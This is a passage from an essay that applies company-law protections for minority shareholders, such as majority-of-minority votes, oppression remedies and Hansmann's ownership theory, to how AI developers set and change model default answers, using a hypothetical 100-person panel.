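A developer that wanted a self-serving clause could follow the MFW steps. Before drafting the clause, the developer would promise to adopt it only if an independent committee and a majority of users with no financial tie to the company both approved. This would probably work reasonably well for the coding tool. Most users want an honest comparison, much as most shareholders want a higher price, so their vote is some evidence of whether the clause harms them.

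The committee is the harder part. Cloudflare's directors were apparently independent by the usual standards, but the judge, Laster, still suspected them of trying to please the founders. A developer that picks the members of its advisory panel, pays them and decides whether to reappoint them would raise the same suspicion. Laster could examine the directors' messages because shareholders had sued, but outsiders usually can't see how a developer's advisers reached their conclusions.

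The vote would work less well on a moral question, because it relies on the minority having one common interest against the controller, which is roughly true of shareholders in a buyout. In the 100-person example, a majority of the 40 people outside the bloc of 60 is 21, and the bloc of 25 can reach that number alone. The rule gives the bloc of 15 no power and might leave it worse off, because the bloc of 25 could keep an unpopular default such as wording 10 in place, as it could with a class vote.

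There is also a case for protecting a developer's own vision, in Goshen and Hamdani's sense. Anthropic's emphasis on character might look strange to outsiders and still turn out well. A developer that had to defend each clause of a text like Anthropic's before a committee would have a reason to settle for whatever offends nobody. Under Sinclair's test, reviewers would leave the general approach alone and examine only the clauses that serve the developer. But this case is weaker here than in a company, because much of the harm from a mistaken vision falls on people who never chose to back it.

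### Loyalty when nobody profits

Most contested provisions bring the developer no special benefit. Company law faces a similar difficulty when a board must choose between groups of investors whose interests conflict. In *In re Trados Inc. Shareholder Litigation* (2013), venture capital funds held preferred shares in a translation software company and had placed most of its directors. The board sold the company for $60 million. The preferred shareholders were entitled to the first $57.9 million, but a bonus the board had promised the managers for completing a sale took $7.8 million of the price. The preferred shareholders received the remaining $52.2 million, and the common shareholders received nothing.

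Laster, who also decided this case, held that the directors owed their duty of loyalty to the common shareholders where the two groups' interests conflicted. Preferred shareholders can protect themselves with the special terms in their contract, but common shareholders receive whatever is left, so they depend on the directors' judgment. The directors had hardly considered the common shareholders and had used no fair process. They still won, because Laster concluded that the common shares had no realistic prospect of ever being worth anything, which made zero a fair price.

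Conflicts of this kind are not always between preferred and common shareholders. In a later opinion about the company Footprint, Laster let part of a suit by friends and family who had bought early preferred shares continue. They were challenging a cram-down financing, a new round of investment that sharply reduces earlier investors' stakes.

The reasoning in *Trados* suggests that a developer that has to choose between groups should give the most attention to people who cannot protect themselves by other means. Users can often change a setting or switch to a competitor, but a job applicant can't when an employer uses the model to screen their letter. A duty of loyalty would help the applicant more than the user, though the developer's main relationship is with the employer, who pays.

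This helps only when the people without other protection want roughly the same thing. Job applicants probably agree that a model should not reject them for a bad reason, but people who never use the model disagree about killing animals. *Trados* also relied on a single measure of value, which let the judge find that a bad process had cost the common shareholders nothing. No such calculation can show whether a developer harmed the bloc of 25 by ignoring them.

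A court in that position could review little except the process. It could ask whether the developer had considered each group's objections separately, whether it had given its real reasons, and whether the people deciding had something to gain. If it found a fault in the process, the court could send the clause back for a new decision. The developer might then adopt wording 1 again, honestly and after listening to everyone. The duty of loyalty would not prevent this, even if the bloc of 25 had joined the panel because the developer led them to believe their view would count. In small companies, however, courts have been willing to ask what the outvoted owners were entitled to expect.

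## Oppression claims, 1948 to 2026

In 1835, investors set up the Victoria Park Company to buy 180 acres near Manchester and lay out a park with houses. Two shareholders, Richard Foss and Edward Turton, later accused the directors of wasting the company's property, partly through land deals with themselves, and of improperly mortgaging its land. In *Foss v Harbottle* (1843), the judge refused to hear their case because only the company could sue over any harm the directors had done to it, and a majority of its shareholders could choose to approve the deals instead.

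This spared the courts a separate lawsuit from every shareholder who disliked a decision, but it also let wrongdoers who held a majority excuse their own conduct. Judges made exceptions for illegal acts, decisions that required a supermajority, and fraud by the people in control. A shareholder whose complaint fitted none of these could still ask a court to close the company on the ground that this was "just and equitable". University of London teaching material says that minorities generally found it easier to have the company closed than to use the gentler remedies. But closing a healthy business hurts everyone in it, and the shareholder gets only a portion of the proceeds from selling the assets.

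### Britain's remedy for oppression

The Companies Act 1948 gave judges an alternative to closing a company. A member could complain that the people running the company were oppressing some of its members, and if the facts were bad enough to justify closing it, the court could make any other order it thought fit.

The first oppression case to reach the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, was *Scottish Co-operative Wholesale Society v Meyer* (1959). The Society had wanted to enter the rayon trade, which required a government license, and it needed experienced managers to get one. It formed a company with two such men, Meyer and Lucas, but kept most of the shares and appointed three of the five directors. When licensing ended in 1952, the Society moved the trade to one of its own departments and cut off the company's raw materials. The Lords ordered the Society to buy the two men's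 shares at the value they would have had without the oppression. Lord Denning added that directors can oppress shareholders by doing nothing, as the Society's three appointees had done while the Society ruined the company.

*Ebrahimi v Westbourne Galleries* (1972) went further, because the majority had broken no rule. Ebrahimi and Nazar had sold carpets as equal partners before turning the business into a company. Nazar's son then joined and received shares from both men, which gave father and son 60% of the votes. They used those votes to remove Ebrahimi from the board, as the articles allowed. He also lost his income, because the company paid its profits as directors' salaries and never as dividends. The Lords ordered the company closed. Lord Wilberforce said judges may restrain the use of a legal power if the members joined on a personal understanding. He looked for a relationship of trust,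 an agreement that members would help to run the business, and limits on selling the shares.

Parliament replaced "oppressive" with the wider term "unfairly prejudicial" in 1980, and in *O'Neill v Phillips* (1999) the House of Lords had to decide how much the new term covered. Phillips owned a company that stripped asbestos. He gave an employee, O'Neill, 25% of the shares, let him run the business and shared the profits with him equally. They also discussed raising O'Neill's stake to 50%. When the company began to struggle, Phillips took back control, ended the equal split and dropped the talks about raising the stake. By then, O'Neill had guaranteed the company's bank account and mortgaged his house to support it.

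O'Neill still lost, because although Lord Hoffmann accepted that he had reasonably expected more shares, Phillips had never promised them. A shareholder usually has to show that the majority broke the rules or went back on an understanding expressed in words or conduct, even one too informal to enforce as a contract. Hoffmann allowed for other cases, such as when an event destroys the basis on which people joined. He also said that forcing O'Neill out of the business without a fair offer for his shares would have been unfair, but Phillips had kept him on as a director.

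### The British law in 2026

Section 994 of the *Companies Act 2006* now contains the rule. Any member can petition, however small their stake, over a proposed act as well as a past one. *Protection of members against unfair prejudice* (2024), the part of the Act that contains the section, also allows a government minister to petition after certain official investigations, so a case need not depend on a shareholder who can afford to bring one.

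The UK Supreme Court decided two important cases on unfair prejudice petitions in 2026. In *THG Plc v Zedra Trust Company (Jersey) Ltd* (2026), an investor with 13.2% of a company wanted to complain that it had been left out of a free issue of shares more than six years earlier. The judges held by four to one that no statutory time limit applies. They reasoned that section 994 only provides remedies and creates no obligations of its own, and that a judge may choose a different remedy from the one requested. Littleton Chambers' *Supreme Court Limitation Act does not apply to unfair prejudice petitions* (2026) notes that a judge can still refuse or reduce a remedy because of delay.

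The other ruling, *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others v Costa* (2026), concerned the delayed sale of a company, Spring Media. Its shareholders had agreed to work in good faith toward selling it by the end of 2019, and the company put its chairman, Francesco Costa, in charge. He thought a later sale would bring in more money, so he delayed it and let the other directors believe he was following the agreement. The pandemic then destroyed the chance of a profitable sale. Costa argued that he had sincerely tried to do what was best for the company. The UK Supreme Court unanimously held that sincere belief is not enough and a director must also act in good faith. It upheld an order that he buy out Saxon Woods, which had held about 22% of the shares, at their value at the end of 2019.

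### American courts disagree

Courts in the United States have split over whether small companies need such a doctrine. Massachusetts went furthest in protecting minority shareholders. In *Donahue v. Rodd Electrotype* (1975), a family company bought 45 shares from its former controlling shareholder at $800 each, then refused to buy Euphemia Donahue's shares at the same price. The state's highest court held that shareholders in a close corporation (a company with few owners and no market for its shares) owe one another the same loyalty as partners. The company therefore had to offer her the same opportunity or undo the purchase.

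A duty that strict could have prevented a majority from treating two shareholders differently. A year later, in *Wilkes v. Springside Nursing Home* (1976), the court softened it. Four men had invested equally in a nursing home and drew equal pay for working there. After a quarrel, the other three stopped Wilkes's pay and voted him off the board. The court let a majority defend such a decision by showing a legitimate business purpose, which the minority could rebut by showing that a less harmful course would have achieved it. The majority could show no such purpose because Wilkes had done his job properly.

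New York's courts start from what the shareholder expected. In *Kemp & Beatley* (1984), a company had for years distributed profits in proportion to shares. After two longtime employees who together held 20% of the shares left, it began to base the payments on work for the company, so the two got nothing. The state's highest court held that a majority acts oppressively when it substantially defeats expectations it knew or should have known about, if those expectations were reasonable and central to the shareholder's decision to join. North Carolina's courts also count expectations that develop later, as the owners deal with one another. O'Neill would probably have had a better chance under either approach, since neither requires a promise.

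Delaware and Texas refused to follow. In *Nixon v. Blackwell* (1993), the founder of a Delaware company had left voting shares to employees and nonvoting shares to his family. Employees could turn their shares into cash through a company plan and insurance policies, but the family could not. The Delaware Supreme Court found this fair and declined to create special rules for small companies. It said that investors could bargain for protection before they bought shares, and that Delaware already had a statute close corporations could opt into.

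In *Ritchie v. Rupe* (2014), a widow managing an 18% stake in a Texas family company wanted to sell it, but the directors refused to meet possible buyers. A trial court ordered the company to buy the stake for $7.3 million. The Texas Supreme Court reversed the order and abolished the general claim for oppression. A court can still appoint a receiver under a state statute to run the company if its directors abuse their authority, intending to harm a shareholder, and put the company at serious risk.

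The best argument for the Delaware position is that a contract can deal with nearly all of these disputes. Wilkes could have asked for an employment agreement, and Donahue's family could have asked for a right to sell on the same terms as the Rodds. Clear terms cost less than a trial about who expected what, and the other owners can plan around them. Without such terms, a shareholder who simply regrets the investment may allege oppression to make the others buy the shares.

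People who start a business with relatives or friends often don't plan for a quarrel, and heirs such as the family in *Nixon* never took part in the negotiations. Most users of an AI model are more like the heirs, since they can only accept the developer's terms or go elsewhere.

### Canada lets other people complain

Canada's federal oppression remedy dates from 1975. It covers conduct that oppresses, unfairly harms or unfairly disregards the interests of "any security holder, creditor, director or officer". Security holders include bondholders as well as shareholders.

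Current and former security holders, directors and officers can bring a case, as can a federal official and anyone else the judge considers a "proper person". Judges have used this discretion to admit some creditors, including the tax authority after a company paid dividends that left it unable to pay its taxes. A wrongfully dismissed employee can also bring a claim to stop a company from disposing of its assets to avoid paying compensation.

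A judge may let a new kind of person complain but must still find harm to an interest on the statutory list, which does not include those of customers, neighbors or the public. In 2003 an appeal court in Newfoundland and Labrador ruled that the remedy protects shareholders and creditors only in those roles and cannot advance their other personal interests. In 2015 Ontario's appeal court turned away a shareholder who wanted money returned to the company, because an oppression claimant must show harm to their own interests.

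In the leading case, *BCE Inc. v. 1976 Debentureholders* (2008), a company's published statements failed to protect the bondholders who relied on them. A group of investors planned to buy the shares of BCE, the parent of the telephone company Bell Canada, at about 40% above their market price. Bell Canada would guarantee roughly $30 billion of the debt for the deal. This made its existing bonds riskier, and they lost about 20% of their value. The bondholders pointed to Bell Canada's past statements that it was committed to keeping a high credit rating.

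The Supreme Court of Canada set out a test in two steps:

1. Did the claimant reasonably hold the expectation? A judge considers ordinary business practice, the size and nature of the company, the relationship between the parties, past conduct, and any promises or statements. It also matters whether the claimant could have taken precautions, and whether the company resolved the competing interests fairly.
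2. Did the company violate that expectation through oppression, unfair prejudice or unfair disregard of a relevant interest? A disappointed expectation alone is not enough.

The bondholders failed at the first step. Bell Canada had published warnings alongside its statements about the credit rating, and the bondholders could have negotiated a contractual right against a deal like this one. They could reasonably expect only that the directors would consider their interests, which the directors had done. This is a modest right for investors who had lost a fifth of their investment, though most were professionals who understood bond contracts.

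### What a court can order

Once a claim succeeds, judges in Britain and Canada have a wide choice of orders:

- **Stop or act.** The court can forbid the conduct or make the company do something it has failed to do.
- **Change the rules.** Judges in both countries can amend the company's articles. A British judge can also forbid the company to alter them without the court's permission.
- **Change who is in charge.** The Canadian statute allows a judge to replace directors or appoint a receiver.
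- **Repair the loss.** A Canadian court can cancel a transaction or award compensation, and British courts can also order payment.
- **Let somebody investigate or sue.** A British court can allow a shareholder to sue in the company's name, and a Canadian one can order an investigation.
- **Separate the parties.** The court can order one side to buy the other's shares, and in Canada it can close the company.

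British judges usually order a buyout. In companies that resemble partnerships, they normally award the shareholder a proportionate share of the company's value, even though a minority stake would sell for less on its own. A 26% shareholder in a company worth £1 million, for instance, would get £260,000. As with appraisal, the dissenter receives money for the shares but doesn't change what the majority does.

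Critics say the British remedy protects shareholders badly. The claimant needs evidence of an informal understanding, may lose for having gone along with the conduct at first, and risks paying the other side's legal costs. A claimant who wants to stay in the business will probably have to sell, and a reasonable offer from the majority can end the case before trial. Cases can also be slow. In *THG*, the investor filed its petition in 2019 and asked to add the complaint about the free shares in 2022, and the courts took until 2026 to decide that the complaint's age did not bar it.

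One explanation is that the remedy really protects the company, by drawing complaints into a single difficult procedure and giving judges a reason to refuse shareholders other ways of suing. This accounts for the high hurdles, but it probably understates how much the threat of a petition achieves. A majority that knows a judge may order a buyout has a reason to offer one early, and such cases never reach court. The explanation is still a useful warning about AI developers, who might welcome a complaints procedure that rarely changes anything because they could send critics there instead of answering them in public.

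### The bloc of 15 complains

In a further hypothetical involving the 100-person panel, the developer has adopted wording 5 as its default answer on killing animals for food. In June, the model begins giving wording 1 without any announcement. The bloc of 15, which had wanted wording 5, objects. Until now its only recourse would have been public pressure, as it was for the users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

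The bloc first has to prove that something changed. Suppose its members asked the model the same question 200 times in May and received wording 5 in 180 of the answers, but in June they received it in only 12. That would be good evidence of a change, but it would not reveal the cause. The developer may have chosen wording 1, or training on an unrelated subject may have changed the answer by accident.

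Next comes the expectation. The statements below are invented, but developers have published some that resemble them.

| What the developer had published | What the bloc could reasonably expect |
|---|---|
| "The default answer is wording 5." | The model will usually give wording 5 while this text stands |
| "We will announce changes to defaults 30 days in advance." | Notice, and time to object |
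| "The panel will vote before we change a default it has considered." | A vote, though not a win |
| "Our model treats moral questions objectively." | Very little, since people disagree about which wording is objective |
| "We may revise any default, and our models make mistakes." | No guarantee that wording 5 will last or that every answer will match it |

The promise of a vote is the strongest, especially if members gave up their time because of it. The last statement works like Bell Canada's warnings. OpenAI, for example, says that its models do not fully match its Model Spec, so one odd answer could hardly defeat a reasonable expectation. But a general warning about mistakes shouldn't excuse a developer that knows its model has abandoned a published default and doesn't disclose it.

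Whether the harm was unfair would depend on what the developer knew and did:

- If training caused the change by accident, nobody has acted unfairly yet. Once the bloc reports it, though, a developer that neither fixes the model nor corrects the text is in much the same position as the directors in *Meyer* who did nothing.
- If staff chose wording 1 and hid the choice, the bloc has a strong case. They may sincerely believe that wording 1 is better, but Costa sincerely believed in a later sale.
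- If the developer announced the proposal, held the vote and lost no ballots, the bloc has no case, however much it dislikes the result.

A developer that made the change deliberately could still try the defense from *Wilkes*. It might show that users found wording 5 evasive, which is a legitimate reason to replace it. The bloc could answer that the developer could have announced the change first and kept wording 5 as a setting. The defense would probably fail, because the developer could have done both and still improved the default for everyone else.

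### Who would hear the complaint?

No court would hear an oppression claim from the bloc under company law, because its members own no shares in the developer. Canada's "proper person" rule would not help either, since a user's interest in a moral answer is not on the statutory list. The developer would have to create a complaints body, write it into its terms of service or charter, and agree to obey its decisions. If the developer could ignore the decisions or dismiss the people who made them, it would still be judging its own conduct.

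The body would need rules on who can complain. In New York, only holders of at least 20% of a company's votes can bring an oppression case. On the panel, that threshold would let the bloc of 25 complain but not the bloc of 15. Under the British rule, any one of the 15 could complain. Separate complaints from a model's millions of users would overwhelm the body, but it could accept one complaint about each change and treat it as representing the rest. It could also appoint an advocate, with a power like the British minister's, to bring complaints for people who have no account with the developer.

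The body would also need access to the developer's records, especially the instructions to graders, the test results and the internal log of changes. Without them, the bloc could show that the answers had changed but could seldom show whether anyone had intended the change. Users might take months to notice a concealed change, so a short deadline for complaints would reward concealment. To avoid the worst fault of the British system, the developer could pay for the procedure whichever side wins, and the body could dismiss weak complaints quickly.

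If the bloc won, the most natural order would be to restore wording 5 until the developer has given notice and held the vote. Because the wording is produced by a trained model and not just written in a document, the order should set a measurable target, such as the model using wording 5 in at least 90% of repeated tests. The body could also forbid further changes to that default without its permission and require the developer to publish the decision alongside the behavior specification.

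The panel would then vote, and the bloc of 60 would adopt wording 1. The 15 would have gained some time, a chance to persuade people and an official finding that the developer had broken its promise, but these are worth much less than a say over the outcome.

The closest equivalent to a buyout would be a permanent setting that gives wording 5 to each of the 15 in their own conversations. By Hoffmann's reasoning, a developer might end the case by promptly offering such a setting. It would satisfy a member who wants a balanced answer for personal use, but another member may object that wording 1 misleads strangers. The Ontario ruling suggests that the body would reject that complaint because the harm is not the member's own, unless its founding rules said otherwise.

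### The reviewer's own values

A serious objection to this body is that "fair" can mean whatever the person deciding thinks is right. A reviewer who believes killing animals is wrong may find the move to wording 1 unfair and sincerely think the missing notice was the reason. The panel would then have let one person's views override the decision of 60 people.

British judges had the same worry about section 994's predecessor. In *O'Neill*, Hoffmann quoted an earlier judge's remark that the court "does not sit under a palm tree", meaning that it cannot hand out whatever justice it likes. He wanted lawyers to be able to tell their clients whether a case was likely to succeed, because these cases were long and expensive. He therefore tied fairness to what the parties had promised each other.

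The same answer works fairly well for model rules. Reviewers don't need an opinion about meat to decide whether the developer promised notice and whether it gave any. They can also check whether they are judging the wording instead of the notice by asking if they would decide the case the same way with the facts reversed. If the developer had secretly moved the default from wording 5 to wording 10, the blocs of 15 and 60 would both have the same complaint about notice.

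A reviewer would still have to judge how much a vague promise of objectivity covers, and whether a developer's reason for a change is good enough under *Wilkes*. On those points, the safest course is to send the decision back to the developer and explain what went wrong. A body that chose between wording 1 and wording 5 itself would need a better basis for its authority than its members' good judgment.

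Tying fairness to promises lets a developer escape review by promising nothing. Companies that read *BCE* learned to put warnings next to their commitments, and a developer facing a strict complaints body might delete its promise of notice altogether. A small duty that the developer cannot disclaim, such as announcing any deliberate change to a published default, would prevent the worst of this. All three blocs have a reason to want that rule, since any of them could be the next to lose an answer it relied on, so the reviewer could enforce it without taking a side about animals.

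Even with that duty, the body would mostly serve people who have dealt with the developer and can point to something it told them. A job applicant whose letter an employer screens with the model has probably never read anything the developer published, so they would have a real injury but no broken promise to complain about.

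## Attempts to carry these protections beyond investors, 1996 to 2026

Company law does little for that job applicant because it mainly protects people who have put money into a company. But other groups can own companies too. Farmers own many of the businesses that market their crops, and policyholders own mutual insurance companies. In a 1996 book, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained which groups end up owning which companies, and his explanation also suggests when people other than investors can govern something together.

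### Why farmers owned fertilizer companies

Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, restates the theory. He uses the word "patrons" for everyone who sells to a firm or buys from it, including investors, who supply it with capital. Patrons who don't own the firm risk exploitation by it. Patrons who do own it have to supervise its managers, bear its risks and make decisions together. The most efficient owner is the group *j* with the lowest value of

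*Oⱼ* + Σᵢ *Kᵢⱼ*

where *Oⱼ* is what ownership costs group *j*, and *Kᵢⱼ* is what it costs group *i* to deal with a firm that group *j* owns.

Suppose investors own an AI developer. Supervising its managers costs them $10 million a year, and users lose $40 million a year because the model quietly favors the developer's other products, for a total of $50 million. If users owned the developer, investors might lose $15 million a year by financing a firm they didn't control. Users should then own it if governing it together costs them less than $35 million a year.

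Early in the twentieth century, American farmers couldn't check the quality of the fertilizer and hybrid seed they bought, and investor-owned producers took advantage of this. Farmers responded by setting up supply companies that they owned. Investor-owned firms regained the market only when buyers could verify quality, partly because of federal disclosure rules. Users of an AI model can't easily check what they are getting either, which is a reason to give them either some control or much better information.

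But the farmers all wanted good fertilizer. Hansmann wrote in a 1988 article, quoted by the economics blog Anti-Dismal (2018), that "homogeneity of interest appears to be an especially important consideration" in whether a group can manage the costs of ownership. He thought this helped explain why investor-owned companies are so common and worker-owned ones so rare, despite worker ownership's other advantages. Investors mostly want a higher return, while workers have more to argue about. A review of Hansmann's book, *The Ownership of Enterprise*, gives the example of older employees who prefer safer policies than younger ones do.

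On this theory, users could probably decide together whether a model should secretly advertise, but they would find it much harder to agree on what it should say about killing animals.

Anti-Dismal's *The ownership of firms* (2018) summarizes Hansmann's comparison of markets and voting. A market tends to satisfy the customers who are about to leave, a majority vote satisfies the median member, and efficiency usually calls for what suits the average member. The median member is likely to be closer to the average than the departing customers are, so Hansmann doesn't conclude that people who disagree should leave everything to the market.

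In the 100-person panel, if the bloc of 25 would cancel its subscriptions over the answer and nobody else would, a developer might adopt wording 10 to keep those customers. A vote would produce wording 1. The average first choice is 3.85. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from a person's first choice, wording 4 has the lowest total dissatisfaction, at 1,455, compared with 2,265 for wording 1 and 5,235 for wording 10. The vote does better than the market here, but it gives no weight to the preferences of 40 people.

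Customers have also had votes in companies. Many early corporations limited the voting power of large shareholders, and *The Evolution of Shareholder Voting Rights* argues that these limits generally protected shareholders as consumers. Local merchants, farmers and landowners bought shares in a transport company or a bank because they needed the service, and the limits kept a monopolist or competitor from taking control. This is a close precedent for giving users votes on price or privacy, although those shareholders wanted much the same thing as each other.

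### Shareholders with moral aims

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales think shareholders care about more than money and should be able to vote accordingly. In *The New Corporate Governance*, they point to shareholders who press companies for environmental and social changes that may lower the companies' market value. Milton Friedman had argued that companies should make profits and leave good works to their shareholders, who could spend the money as they liked. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales propose that managers follow their investors' preferences instead, and suggest votes on company policy as one way to learn them.

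Friedman's division of labor fails when shareholders can't undo a harm as cheaply as the company can avoid it. Suppose a factory saves $100 by dumping waste in a river, and the waste would cost $300 to clean up. Even if its shareholders donated the whole $100 to the cleanup, the river would still be dirty. Altiorem's summary *Companies should maximize shareholder welfare not market value* describes the case for voting as strongest where a company cannot separate the harm from its production.

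The same example shows why a vote might stop the dumping. The owner of one of the company's 100 shares gains $1 from it. If this owner counts each dollar of harm to strangers as a loss of one cent, the harm counts as a $3 loss, and the owner votes against dumping. Counting each dollar of harm as just over a third of a cent would be enough. In their summary on Oxford Law Blogs, *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), Hart and Zingales stress that shareholders need to be only slightly socially responsible for voting to matter in a number of cases. Hart adds in his lecture abstract for the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings that voting reaches the best outcome for society only under some conditions.

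A model's default answer resembles the factory's waste in that someone who thinks it misleads millions of strangers can't repair the damage with a donation. That is a good case for letting people vote on the answer itself. But everyone in the factory example agrees that a dirty river is bad, and they differ only in how much they care. On the panel, the bloc of 25 thinks wording 1 does harm, while the bloc of 60 may think the same of wording 10, so they would disagree more strongly if both cared more about strangers.

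Hart and Zingales would also give the votes to investors, in most companies in proportion to their shares. A large shareholder's moral views would therefore carry more weight than a small shareholder's, and a user's would carry none. *Maximizing shareholder welfare* criticizes many of the assumptions behind their account and sets out principles that any shareholder-centered proposal must meet to be ethically legitimate. Hart and Zingales's theory establishes that companies can put moral questions to a vote, but it does not protect those who lose the vote.

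### Running a government by company rules

The most ambitious attempt to extend minority shareholder protections is Chander's *Minorities, Shareholder and Otherwise*, a 2003 essay in the *Yale Law Journal* that compares minority shareholders with racial minorities. It contrasts two ideas of equality in American law: constitutional law increasingly treats people equally by ignoring their race, while company law takes account of differences in power and gives the weaker side extra attention.

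He supports this with a new reading of famous cases. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), Henry Ford refused to raise dividends and said he wanted to benefit the public. The court held that he had violated his duty to the shareholders. Lawyers usually cite the case as proof that directors must maximize shareholders' wealth. But Ford himself owned 58% of the company, so the court was protecting the other shareholders, and it wrote of his duties to "protesting, minority stockholders". The case counts against expecting minority rights to favor ethics over profit, because here the minority wanted the dividends.

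Chander then proposes two thought experiments. If a company followed constitutional rules, the majority would decide within the limits of a founding charter that promised everyone equal protection, but no duty of loyalty would stop controlling shareholders from exploiting the other shareholders for personal profit. If a government followed company rules, the majority would still decide, but minorities could sue for oppression over an unfair distribution of public resources. A majority that steered most road repairs to its own neighborhoods might have to prove the allocation was fair.

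The second experiment might include cumulative voting, which has already been used in both politics and business. Under this rule, a voter has as many votes as there are seats to fill and can give them all to one candidate. John Stuart Mill recommended such methods for parliaments. Illinois adopted the rule in 1870 for its state house and its companies' boards, and by the late 1940s 22 states required it for companies. By 2003 no state constitution required it for companies, and few modern companies choose it. Opponents called the law professor Lani Guinier a "quota queen" when she proposed using it in politics again.

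With *N* voters and *D* seats, a group that votes together needs more than *N*/(*D* + 1) members to be sure of a seat. If the 100-person panel elected a five-member committee this way, a bloc would need 17 people, so the bloc of 25 would get a seat and the bloc of 15 might not. With six seats, 15 people would be enough. The committee would still decide by majority, so a seat would give the minority information and a hearing but no power to block decisions.

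Chander considers four differences that might justify protecting shareholders more than racial minorities:

- **Property.** Shares are property, and the law takes special care of it. He answers that company law also aims to increase wealth, and that more people could hold property if the law protected racial minorities better.
- **History.** Companies have no equivalent of slavery or segregation. This is a reason to give racial minorities more protection.
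- **Exit and entry.** A shareholder in a public company can sell, and chose to buy in the first place. Most citizens did not choose their country and cannot easily leave it, so they need more protection too.
- **Vagueness.** Racial domination may seem too indefinite for a court to identify. But judges regularly decide whether somebody "controls" a company or whether a deal is "fair".

His argument about exit is the strongest of these. On his account, the lack of a free choice is a reason to protect people, so a developer can't dismiss an applicant's complaint merely because the applicant never signed up for the model.

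He also has to explain which minorities count, since everybody belongs to some minority. A Texan who owns shares alongside New Yorkers gets no special protection for being Texan, because New Yorkers have little history of ganging up on Texans and there is little reason to expect them to. Protection in company law depends on experience and on who holds power. A developer could similarly check whether the same people keep losing. The bloc of 25 would not become a protected minority by losing one vote about animals, but it might if it also lost all 20 of the panel's other questions to the same majority.

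Chander wants to challenge constitutional law's reluctance to consider minority status at all, and he says he is not proposing that it borrow company law's mechanisms. His essay therefore does not directly support using appraisal or class votes outside companies, but it does support asking who has power over whom before deciding what counts as equal treatment.

### Does company law really favor minorities?

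Several scholars answered Chander's essay. Gathii (2006) replied in the *National Black Law Journal* with *Minority Rights in Corporate Law*, and the *Yale Law Journal* held an online symposium two years later. The sharpest criticism in the symposium came from the company-law scholar Stephen Bainbridge. His *There Is No Affirmative Action for Minorities, Shareholder and Otherwise* (2008) argues that Chander had misread company law from the start.

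Bainbridge points out that Sinclair won on two of the three transactions the minority challenged, because only the oil contract involved self-dealing. He also cites *Unocal*, in which the court allowed a board to exclude one minority shareholder, Mesa, from an offer to buy back shares.

Chander (2008), in *Corporate Law's Distributive Design*, has a good answer to the second example. Mesa was trying to take over the company with an offer that would pay early sellers well and leave the others with junk bonds. By excluding Mesa, the board protected the other small shareholders from a future controller. Chander also says that his theory requires judges to be vigilant on the minority's behalf but doesn't require the minority to win every case (Chander 2008, *Critical Corporate Law, Colorblind Constitutional Law*).

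Bainbridge's best case is *Mendel v. Carroll*. The Carroll family controlled Katy Industries and proposed to buy out the other shareholders at about $26 a share. An outsider then offered about $28. The family withdrew its proposal and refused to sell its own shares, which blocked the better offer and left the minority with neither price. The court held that the board had no duty to use the company's power against the family. Chander's reply does not discuss this ruling, but it defends the general rule that controllers may keep the premium when they sell their shares, arguing that an active market in control disciplines managers and so helps small shareholders in the long run. That may be true, but the argument is hard to disprove because the minority's losses can be counted as long-term gains.

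Bainbridge is right that company law does not favor minorities by giving them more than their share. Chander concedes this and withdraws a footnote that had defined affirmative action partly as a disproportionate share of the benefits. A weaker form of his central claim survives: judges watch controllers more closely than they watch small shareholders, but they mostly prevent controllers from taking more than their share. This narrower protection does little for the bloc of 25, which wants a different answer and isn't accusing anyone of taking anything.

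Bainbridge and Chander also disagree about what kind of company a country resembles. Bainbridge chooses the large public company because citizens have different interests and somebody has to decide for them. Chander chooses the small private company because its members can't easily leave. A widely used AI model can resemble both. An employee whose firm has chosen the model is about as stuck as Wilkes was as a minority shareholder in his nursing home company, but the model's users are too numerous and divided to run it like partners.

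### Whether protecting minorities pays

Chander argues that company law protects small shareholders both because this is fair and because people invest more readily when they don't expect a controller to take their money. For the second reason, he relies on a well-known comparison of countries.

Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny scored the laws of 49 countries in *Law and Finance* (1998), giving one point for each of six shareholder rights, including voting by mail, cumulative voting and a remedy for oppressed minorities. Countries in the English common-law tradition averaged 4.0 points, Scandinavian countries 3.0, and countries in the French and German traditions 2.3. Their companion article of 1997 reported that shares held by outside investors were worth 60% of national income in the average common-law country and 21% in the average French-tradition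 country.

Holger Spamann then checked the legal data with the help of local lawyers. In *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010), he corrected the scores of 33 of 46 countries. The correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.53. With the corrected scores, common-law countries no longer had clearly stronger shareholder rights, and the link between those rights and larger stock markets disappeared.

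The difference in market size did not depend on the scores, so it still holds, but it needs another explanation. A newer measure gave some support for minority protection. For a 2008 study, Simeon Djankov and three of the original economists asked lawyers in 72 countries how their law would treat the same deal, in which a controller has the company buy trucks from another firm he owns. Stock markets were larger where the law made such a deal harder. This doesn't prove that the law made the markets larger, because countries with many investors may demand better laws.

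Scholars still argue about these measures, which count rights on paper and can miss whether anyone is able to use them. Kang's *Taking Voting Leverage and Anti-Director Rights More Seriously* challenges how the theory handles voting power. Koh's *Direct Suits and Derivative Actions* argues that researchers and the World Bank treated suits on the company's behalf as the main protection and undervalued suits that shareholders bring for themselves.

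The evidence therefore supports rules against self-dealing better than it supports a general list of minority rights. Even if protection attracts capital, the same reason may not apply to AI users. A developer needs money from investors, but it can earn plenty from users who dislike some of its defaults. Delgado, another participant in the symposium, argues that the majority protects minority shareholders because it profits from doing so, but acts only halfheartedly against racism because ending it would not be profitable. If he is right, developers will protect outvoted users mainly when they would otherwise lose customers or face a law.

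### Law as a source of methods for AI

In 2026, researchers began to describe using law to design AI systems as its own field, called legal alignment. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) says earlier writers treated law mainly as a way to penalize bad conduct. He would also use it as a source of worked-out solutions for a model to imitate.

Boeglin's example is a user who asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a day when a famous race has pushed the price to $1,000. He divides the model's problem into four parts. It must stay within its authority (control), identify whose wishes to serve (orientation), infer those wishes (divination) and respect limits on how it may satisfy them (ethics). The law has rules for each part. For instance, a human agent's duty of loyalty would bar the model from choosing a worse room because it earned OpenAI a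 higher commission, much as the law barred Sinclair from favoring its own oil company.

Agency law works well when one person gives the orders. In a private conversation, it would favor letting each member of the panel choose a wording. It offers little help in setting the default wording, because the agent then has 100 principals who want different things.

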